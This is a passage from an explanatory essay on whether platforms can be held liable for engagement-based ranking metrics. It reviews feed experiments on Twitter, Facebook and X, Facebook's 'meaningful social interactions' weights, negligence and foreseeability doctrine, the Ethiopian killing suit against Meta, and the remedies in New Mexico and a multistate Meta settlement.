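At zero, ranking makes no difference to the tweets' reach, and at 100 per cent ranking doubles their reach. The researchers, several of whom worked at Twitter, applied the measure to 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries, from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada the figures were 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, and in Britain 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

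When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. If ranking brings each of two politicians 100 extra readers, their party gains 200 readers if they are all different people, but only 100 if both politicians gain the same people. In a lawsuit accusing Twitter of political bias, the plaintiff would cite the party figures and Twitter would cite the individual ones.

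Huszár and colleagues did not claim to know why the gap existed. The ranked feed differed from the other in its weights, model, hand-made rules and inclusion of tweets from strangers, and the experiment did not test these separately. The parties may have used Twitter differently, so a metric that took no account of politics could have favoured whichever party wrote tweets that people responded to. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking changed during the experiment, partly because of the experiment's own results.

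This might be enough under a law that holds a company responsible for results, but it would not help a plaintiff who had to prove that Twitter had set its weights badly. Ali and colleagues' experiment with job ads similarly showed a skew without locating its source.

### What Facebook's null results rule out

The best-known experiments on ranking found no effect on people's politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

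The change led people to spend much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But people's opinions on issues, knowledge of politics and dislike of the other party did not detectably change.

Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, Guess's team removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, which reduced the political news they saw and their knowledge of current events, but not their polarisation. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023), studied 23,377 users and cut the treated group's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight measures of political attitudes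 changed.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that Facebook's ranking was rapidly turning ordinary American adults against each other in late 2020. Three months without the ranking made no measurable difference to polarisation, although the researchers had expected the date-order feed to reduce it. The samples were large, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

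They are weaker evidence about the metric. The date-order feed was better in one respect and worse in another, as one would expect if engagement weights were promoting insults while Facebook's other corrections were holding back unreliable sites. An experiment that removes both at once can find little overall effect even if one does harm and the other prevents it. Date order is also an odd substitute for a better metric, and people who sue over a comment weight aren't asking for it. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* points out that it gives no protection against people who post constantly, and that users liked it less.

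In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, which Guess's team had not reported. The default feed used as the control was therefore not the usual one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during this period.

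Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the default feed than in a feed sorted by date. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall, the default feed without them would still have had roughly a fifth less than the date-sorted feed. This estimate is crude because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes were not in place for the whole experiment. The criticism therefore reduces the apparent benefit of Facebook's ranking without reversing it. It leaves open whether Facebook's usual feed, with more of this material in it, would have affected people's attitudes.

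Meta said it had been open about the measures. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, told *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Wagner had earlier called the studies "rigorous" but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. The academics had the final say over what they published.

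### Turning an algorithm on and turning it off

A more basic reason why switching off a ranking might show nothing is that the effects of past use can persist. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) calls this hysteresis and compares such a test to taking long-time Duolingo users off the language app for a week. They would still speak the language, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. A user who has spent ten years on Facebook may likewise keep attitudes that the feed helped to form. Narayanan, the State's expert in New Mexico, co-wrote the paper.

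They also object that people in an experiment affect one another. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through ranked feeds and shared. If ranking changes what politicians and journalists write, it changes everyone's feed, including the control group's. An experiment on individuals would then miss most of the effect.

The argument is sound, but it isn't evidence of harm. If no feasible experiment could detect an effect on society, plaintiffs, who have the burden of proof, can't claim that such experiments support them either. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention studies that use accidents of timing, such as when an area got internet access, and that fairly consistently link social media to hate crime and falling trust. Those studies concern social media as a whole, so they provide even less evidence about ranking weights than Guess's does.

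An experiment on X was able to test the first objection. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and one in date order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on one or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using date order before, so the researchers could see what happened when people started using the algorithm as well as when they stopped:

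| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Put Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none of those in the second column are. People who started using the algorithm saw more posts by conservative activists and followed some of those accounts. People who stopped using it kept following the accounts they had already found. Neither group became more or less hostile to the other party.

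Switching on an algorithm for people who haven't been using it comes close to showing what the algorithm caused, which is the issue in the but-for test. Facebook's null results came from switching it off for people who had used it for years, so they are better evidence about whether stopping now would help than about the original cause.

The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen date order were older and better educated, and although Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, they couldn't rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control. The results for switching the algorithm on come from only about 1,200 people. The experiment also again compared a whole algorithm with date order. The average post had about 13,200 likes in the ranked feed and 2,800 in the date-ordered one, which fits an engagement metric. But the ranked feed also showed 58 per cent fewer posts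 from news organisations, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that came from the weights, the model or a rule written by someone at X.

### Changing the posts

Other researchers have altered the output of the platform's algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under another title, used a browser extension to reorder X's feed before users saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down some users' feeds and added more such posts to other users' feeds. It left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In the summer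 of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw about 91 per cent fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw 23 per cent more became 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for the first group could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4 degrees. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but this effect had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment.

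This shows that what a feed contains can change how people feel, which the Facebook experiments had given reason to doubt. To blame X's metric, a plaintiff would also have to show that the metric puts such posts in the feed. Piccardi and colleagues think it probably does, since political posts get more engagement than others. But among political posts, they found that hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones. Milli's study supports this step better, because Twitter's ranking did favour hostile tweets. Combining the two studies means assuming that a similar process was at work in both, although they covered different years and defined hostility differently.

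Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that defied political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

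Taken together, the five alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Only two alternatives had a significant effect individually. One added news, and the other moved insults down and constructive posts up. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Participants, mainly those shown added news or posts that defied stereotypes, reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

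With the alternative rankings, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A company that says it can't afford a different ranking would have to explain why these rankings changed use so little. But the extension worked only on desktop computers. It also started with the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already chosen, so Stray and colleagues added a second goal to the company's metric instead of replacing it. They tested whether a better feed was possible, which bears on defective design, but they didn't measure how much of the harm the original metric had caused.

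### From an average to one plaintiff

Nearly everyone in these experiments was an adult answering questions about politics. Gauthier's participants averaged about 50 years old. His team and Stray's both looked for effects on well-being and found none, but that is weak evidence about someone like K.G.M., who said she started using Instagram at nine.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. A feed that slightly cheered up 990 people and drove ten to despair might show no effect on average well-being, yet those ten could still have good claims. Piccardi's average shift of 2 degrees might mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot. The experiment can't identify which people the feed affected, because nobody can observe the same person using both feeds over the same week.

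On the invented platform, the new feed harmed 26 users in 1,000, and 14 of them would have avoided harm under the old metric. If the new metric protected nobody, a harmed user picked at random has a 54 per cent chance of being one of the 14. Civil courts generally decide what is more likely than not, so on statistics alone this user would narrowly succeed in blaming the metric. The same user would fail to blame the new model, because the chance that it made the difference is 10 in 26, or 38 per cent.

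If ten harms from unrelated causes, such as family violence, are added to every version of the feed, the new metric does as much damage as before. But the chance that it harmed a particular harmed user falls to 14 in 36, or 39 per cent, and all 36 would lose their suits. Zachary Ward's estimate in New Mexico, that social media accounted for 21 per cent of children's mental health concerns, has the same weakness in a suit by one child. The State could use it because it was suing over harm to the public.

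An individual plaintiff therefore needs evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began, how many hours she spent on the app and what else was happening in her life. The company may hold evidence that no experiment could supply. If it has kept the candidate posts and predictions from her account, its engineers could rescore the posts with different weights or a different model and list the ones she would have seen instead. The list would be reliable for the first session or two but less so after that, because she would have clicked on different things and those clicks would have changed what the feed showed her next.

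## Whether the harm was foreseeable when the metric was chosen

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the metric did harm and that a reasonable company would have expected harm of that kind, either when it chose the metric or later, when it could have changed it. Platforms can answer that nobody can predict what a model will learn from billions of clicks.

The law can usually hold people responsible for a harm even if they could not have predicted how it would come about. In 1958 workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was exploring it when a lamp fell in and exploded, burning him severely. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords ruled in his favour because the workmen could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though they could not have expected an explosion. American courts follow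 much the same rule. By this reasoning, if a company could expect its formula to promote abuse, it is no excuse that nobody there could guess which features of a post the model would pick up on.

Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos cement cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals at an English factory. A splash was foreseeable, but instead the cover reacted with the heat, and a minute or two later the vat erupted and burned a worker standing nearby. The court ruled for the employer, although a splash would have caused much the same burns. A platform would cite this case to argue that it expected some bad-tempered comments, but not a change in how political parties campaign.

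Foreseeability also affects how much care a company must take. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million. If a company reasonably puts the chance of that loss at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000 and the company may omit the precaution. If its own researchers then raise the estimate to 10 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million and omitting the precaution becomes negligent, even though the design has not changed.

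The fullest public record of a company learning about its metric concerns Facebook's News Feed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to American regulators and Congress, and journalists obtained copies.

### Before the launch

During 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, and they were writing fewer posts of their own. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, staff put together the first version in just over a month, with these points:

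| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Chose an emoji reaction, or reshared without adding text | 5 |
| Replied to an event invitation | 15 |
| Wrote a "significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people shared only a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

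The company publicly said the change was for users' benefit. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour "posts that inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from training videos and memos that the company also wanted to stop the fall in engagement. Both motives were probably real, but neither matters much to a negligence claim.

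Before choosing the metric, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and it tried three versions of the scale on some users. But Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the documents didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook had learned that people value comments, but it hadn't learned which posts they comment on. It also knew that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet it gave the full 30 points to a reshare with a few words added.

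There were some warnings. In his announcement, Mosseri promised that the company would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company knew that publishers would chase comments. Since 2017 it had also given emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* report (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), quotes a staff member's warning that favouring "controversial" posts could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", and a colleague's reply, "It's possible."

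A claim based only on what Facebook knew in January 2018 would be arguable but not strong. It was reasonable to hope that conversations among friends would be friendly, and the change did bring some benefits, since content from close contacts proved more trustworthy. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the *Journal* that the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. A plaintiff could argue that Facebook should therefore have spent more than a month on the change.

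### After the first warnings

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula was rewarding divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that nearly every white person had supposedly made. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic under the new formula, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

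In April 2019 two researchers reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The Polish figure is only a staff estimate, and parties have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own behaviour. Facebook's data scientists had better evidence. They found that "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", and that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts.

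None of this proves that the metric caused the anger, but a company can have a duty to act before it has proof. A car maker that receives a dozen reports of failing brakes has to investigate, even if some of the drivers are lying. Once Facebook's researchers had described in memos what the formula was promoting, the company no longer had to predict what its model would learn.

A Facebook case resembles the exploding lamp. The company often halved a suspect post's score, which usually pushed it well down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top even when halved. Apparently nobody had expected this, but it led to the harm the demotions were meant to prevent, since people saw the bad posts anyway.

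### After a fix was refused

Facebook's data scientists proposed several remedies. One was to reduce "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it was reshared. In early tests, doing this for posts about civic matters and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

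Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In a memo that April she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company was therefore judging fixes to its metric by whether they lowered it, which made it nearly impossible to approve any fix for a harm that came from comments and reshares.

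Facebook took longer to deal with the angry reaction. In 2018 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 staff proposed lowering the weight of "angry", "wow" and "haha", which were more common on toxic posts, and leaving "love" and "sad" higher. The company rejected the idea at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that the "voice of caution" had won. In 2020 it cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

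In Hand's terms, the burden of that precaution turned out to be close to zero. The executives who refused it in 2019 didn't know this, but they could have found out by running the test a year earlier. They also had a respectable reason to hesitate. Some staff argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments, and a company that ranks emotions is making a political judgement whether it wants to or not. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the company dropped some changes for a less respectable reason, fear of a reaction from the right. Facebook denied this.

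A refusal like the one Stepanov recorded can expose a company to punitive damages on top of ordinary ones. In California a jury may award them if it finds malice, which includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it. A data scientist's memo that nobody senior read would not be enough. The Los Angeles jury made such a finding in K.G.M.'s case. The $5,000 penalties in New Mexico also required wilful violations.

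The classic precedent is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages because Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and decided against cheap improvements. Stepanov's memo similarly describes a test, an available fix and a senior executive who declined it to protect a business goal. But Ford's tests showed the tank failing in the kind of crash that burns people, while Facebook's showed false content spreading, which is less directly connected to any particular person's injury. Zuckerberg had also accepted the narrower fix. The memo is good evidence that Facebook knew its formula spread bad material and kept part of the formula anyway, but a plaintiff would need more to prove conscious disregard of anyone's safety.

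### Facebook's account

Zuckerberg defended the 2018 change in a note to employees, published as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*. He wrote that the company made the change because research suggested it was right for people's well-being, even though it knew they would spend less time on Facebook. He also called it illogical to think that Facebook promotes anger for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform did fall, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent on the News Feed among the things that rose.

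Facebook's memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, argued that a ranking change on one platform can't explain divisions that began decades before social media. The experiments from 2020 support this argument, and it is a good reply to anyone who blames Facebook for the state of American politics. It does little to answer a plaintiff who claims only that the formula showed her more abuse. The memo concedes much of that narrower claim when it says that everyone has "a rogue uncle" with extreme views and that the change made users more likely to come across his posts.

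Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, made a similar concession to both newspapers: "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited". He meant it as a defence, and added that Facebook employs a team to find and limit the damage. But if every metric will be exploited somehow, the company could foresee some exploitation before launch, and it has to explain why it didn't look for it sooner.

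### Hindsight and chosen quotations

People who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious beforehand. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. Jurors in a social media trial also judge what was foreseeable after learning of the harm.

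Documents written at the time are the best protection against hindsight bias, because the people who wrote them didn't know the outcome either. But in a company with tens of thousands of employees who write constantly, somebody will have warned of almost anything, and a lawyer who finds the one warning that came true can make it look like common knowledge. Nobody has counted the warnings about MSI that didn't come true.

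The public record is also incomplete. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published parts two, four and five of an internal series explaining the metric, but held back parts one and three as too sensitive. They also describe a presentation arguing that ranking helps bad content spread, with comments underneath from other employees who disagreed.

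The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a sharper version of this complaint about the angry face. It argued that the formula promoted affection far more than anger, because users chose "love" about 25 to 30 times as often and it carried the same weight. Weekly figures from a 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus cite support this: 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at five points for each emoji, anger would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the total from those three. But angry reactions clustered on the worst posts, where they could make up a large share of a post's score. When Facebook stopped counting them, its users saw less misinformation, which selective quotation cannot explain.

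A trial deals with selective quotation better than a newspaper can. Each side can demand documents from the other, and a company that thinks a memo is misleading can show the jury the rest of the file and call the person who wrote the memo to testify.

### Is it safer not to look?

In the same note to employees, Zuckerberg warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects sends the message that "it's safer not to look at all". He thought other companies had already drawn that conclusion, and promised that Facebook would continue its research.

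Some evidence suggests that Meta's lawyers later took the other view. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta disputed this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. The following month Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

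Not every cut is a response to lawsuits. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a list by the campaign group Accountable Tech, includes the break-up of Facebook's civic integrity team in December 2020, before Haugen's leak.

One reply to Zuckerberg is that ignorance is a bad defence to negligence, because negligence also covers what a company ought to have known. A platform that stops studying teenagers can still lose to a plaintiff who shows that a careful company would have studied them. But malice depends on actual knowledge, so a company that doesn't do the research may still avoid punitive damages. Plaintiffs also find it much harder to prove what missing research would have found than to cite existing findings.

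American evidence law already addresses this problem for repairs. A plaintiff generally can't use a later fix to prove that the earlier conduct was negligent, because otherwise companies might be afraid to fix things. Someone harmed in 2019 couldn't use Facebook's later cut in the angry reaction's weight to prove negligence, though she could use it to show that a fix was feasible if Facebook disputed that. The rule usually doesn't cover the studies behind the fix. Legislators could protect platforms' audits the way most states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. But a patient can generally get her own medical records and hire a doctor to read them, whereas K.G.M. had no other way to learn what Meta had found out about its users. Requiring the research is a better solution. The EU's Digital Services Act does much the same by making large platforms assess their risks every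 year, so they can't protect themselves by not doing the research.

### A killing in Ethiopia

On 3 November 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, gunmen shot Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, outside his home in the city of Bahir Dar. Facebook posts had identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the rebels. His son Abrham had reported two posts that gave his father's location, according to allAfrica, and Facebook removed neither before the murder. In December 2022 Abrham sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor moderated posts for the region. The other petitioners are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil rights group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International and says that false posts put him in danger. The petitioners argue that Facebook's algorithm amplified such posts and that the company employed too few people to remove them.

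Facebook had plenty of warning about Ethiopia. Hate speech on the platform was already notorious for its part in the violence in Myanmar. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that the company put Ethiopia in its highest risk category but had no software for detecting hate speech or misinformation there. Facebook also knew of ranking changes that helped. In an undated internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a staff member wrote that demoting posts that had passed through several reshares had reduced inflammatory content in Ethiopia and Sri Lanka. The staff member also noted that the fix for civic and health content was weaker in high-risk countries, because the software missed many civic posts there.

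Some of this evidence also helps Meta. By April 2020 it was already changing the downstream part of the formula in Ethiopia, so it had not ignored the danger. By the time of the murder it had also stopped counting angry reactions, so the petitioners would have to blame the weights on comments and reshares instead.

The killing was also much easier to foresee than the Buffalo shooting, which the New York Court of Appeals, in its November 2026 ruling, did not consider a foreseeable consequence of the platforms' design. The posts named a particular man during a war, and his son had reported them to Facebook. But the son's reports are much better evidence of what Facebook's moderators should have expected in October 2021 than of what its engineers should have expected when they chose the metric in 2017. What the company had learned about reshares by 2020 is stronger evidence for the claim against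 the metric.

Meta has so far argued that the case doesn't belong in Kenya, because the company isn't registered there and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. Section 230 would probably end the case there, as it ended the Rohingya refugees' case. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi rejected Meta's arguments and asked the chief justice to appoint at least three judges. The judges will have to decide whether a platform can be liable for human rights violations when its AI systems amplify harmful content, according to a summary of the ruling by Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project. Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International (2025).

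The petitioners have since applied to add new evidence, and the court set a hearing on Meta's objections for 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), published the day before. No judge has ruled on whether Facebook should have foreseen the murder of Abrham Meareg's father, nearly four years after Meareg sued.

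## Whether a court or regulator can order a different metric

In August 2026 Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's pursuit of engagement had helped to create a public nuisance in New Mexico, but he left the company's ranking formula unchanged. Although finding a metric at fault settles who is liable, to change the metric a judge must also write an order that engineers can follow, that someone can check, and that free-speech law and Section 230 allow.

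### What the New Mexico judge ordered and refused

The State asked Judge Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court to order changes to Meta's algorithms, and he refused in three short paragraphs of a 68-page judgment. He called the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He thought they would interfere too much with Meta's business, like putting a factory into receivership to cure its pollution. He also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because they would change how Meta displays posts.

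That last reason is hard to reconcile with his finding of liability. Earlier in the judgment, he held that Section 230 did not protect Meta because the State was complaining about the platforms' design, not about other people's posts. The two rulings are consistent if the nuisance came from several things, including notifications and poor warnings, that a court can correct without reordering posts. But Meta can argue on appeal that if Section 230 forbids an order to change the ranking, it also forbids holding the company liable for it.

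The complaint about vagueness is easier to defend. Narayanan had testified that Meta could "incorporate safety and well-being goals more closely" in its algorithms. Neither an engineer following that instruction nor a judge enforcing it could tell when Meta had done enough. On similar grounds, Biedscheid rejected the State's request for a child safety monitor. In his factory analogy, the monitor would have chosen both which pollutants to test for and how much of each to allow.

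He was almost as cautious about features. He found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications make the platforms very hard for many teenagers to put down, but he ordered changes only to like counts and notifications, which he thought had the least to do with content. He left autoplay and infinite scroll to legislators. Meta's competitors also use those features and were not defendants, so an order against Meta alone might have damaged its business while teenagers kept scrolling elsewhere.

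Under the order, Meta must stop most notifications to under-18s between 10 pm and 7 am and during school hours. It must also hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees otherwise, and limit them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. According to Meta's data, the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month, so the limit would cut their use by more than a third. It would not help a girl who spends two hours a day watching videos about dieting, because her use is already below the limit.

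Biedscheid relied on education to address rabbit holes, so Meta can keep its formula and teenagers have to learn how to work around it. Meta must show new teenage users an information screen every day for their first 30 days, on subjects that include what a rabbit hole is and how to reset the algorithm.

Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, with $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. The State's expert had proposed a 15-year plan. Biedscheid allowed five years, because a longer plan would have paid to treat harms that don't yet exist. He also reduced the sum to reflect Meta's share of the market, though he didn't give the percentage he used.

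The fund gives Meta little reason to change its formula, because the company owes the same amount whether it weights comments at 30 or at 2 next year. The sum is also little more than a day's revenue for Meta, which took in over $160 billion in 2024. The prospect of more lawsuits is probably a stronger incentive.

PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta said it would appeal and that the order covers only children in New Mexico. Meta's obligations last five years, but the clock stops during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Otherwise, its first progress report is due on 31 December 2026. News From The States (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do.

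### Removing a suggestion without changing its score

Biedscheid did order one change to the recommendation system's output. Meta may "in no circumstances" recommend the account of a user under 18 to an adult with no existing connection to that user. Adults can still search for a particular child by name, so that relatives can find each other.

Suppose Instagram predicts a 30 per cent chance that a certain man will follow a 13-year-old's account if the app suggests it, and a 5 per cent chance that he will follow a cookery account. If the app ranks suggestions by predicted follows, the child's account comes first. Under the order, Meta must remove her account from the list before the man sees it, and the cookery account moves up. Meta has to block this kind of result, but it can keep the 30 per cent prediction in its system and go on ranking accounts by how likely he is to follow them.

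A ban on suggesting teenagers' accounts to adults is easy to check. An investigator can open an account as an adult, follow some teenagers and count how many more Instagram suggests. The count should be zero. Nobody has to decide whether the suggestions came from a bad metric or from something the model learned.

But the ban works only if Meta knows who is under 18. If the 13-year-old has told Instagram she is 20, the filter will let her through and the system will recommend her as before. Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe, but thought a federal children's privacy law prevented him from making Meta collect the data needed to recognise the youngest users. He ordered the company to try to build a model within two years that predicts whether a user is under 13, and described the age measures he adopted as "far from ideal or sufficient". The judge's flat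 rule therefore depends on another learned system, which will also make mistakes.

The ban also applies to accounts, not pictures. A mother's account may contain hundreds of photos of her daughter, but because the account belongs to an adult, the ban would not stop Instagram from recommending it to the same man.

### What Meta agreed to with the other states

Twenty days after the New Mexico judgment, Meta settled a separate suit by 51 attorneys general from other states and territories. They had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial had begun on 18 August in Judge Rogers's court in California, and the settlement ended it before she ruled on who was to blame. She signed the consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks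 teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. The South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Announces SD to Receive Minimum $52 Million* (2026) ranks this among the largest state consumer protection settlements since those with tobacco companies in the 1990s. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarises the main terms, several of which go further than Biedscheid's order:

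| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Use at night | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Off from 10 pm to 7 am and in school hours, with exceptions | Off by default at the same times |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Banned for under-18s |
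| Ranking | No change | Option of a feed that is not personalised |
| Checking | Reports to the court every six months | Independent auditor |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years |

Biedscheid did not order more because he could bind only one company, a problem the settlement also addresses. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine. Meta is holding back about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok adopt similar limits, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The states therefore have a strong financial reason to press Meta's competitors next.

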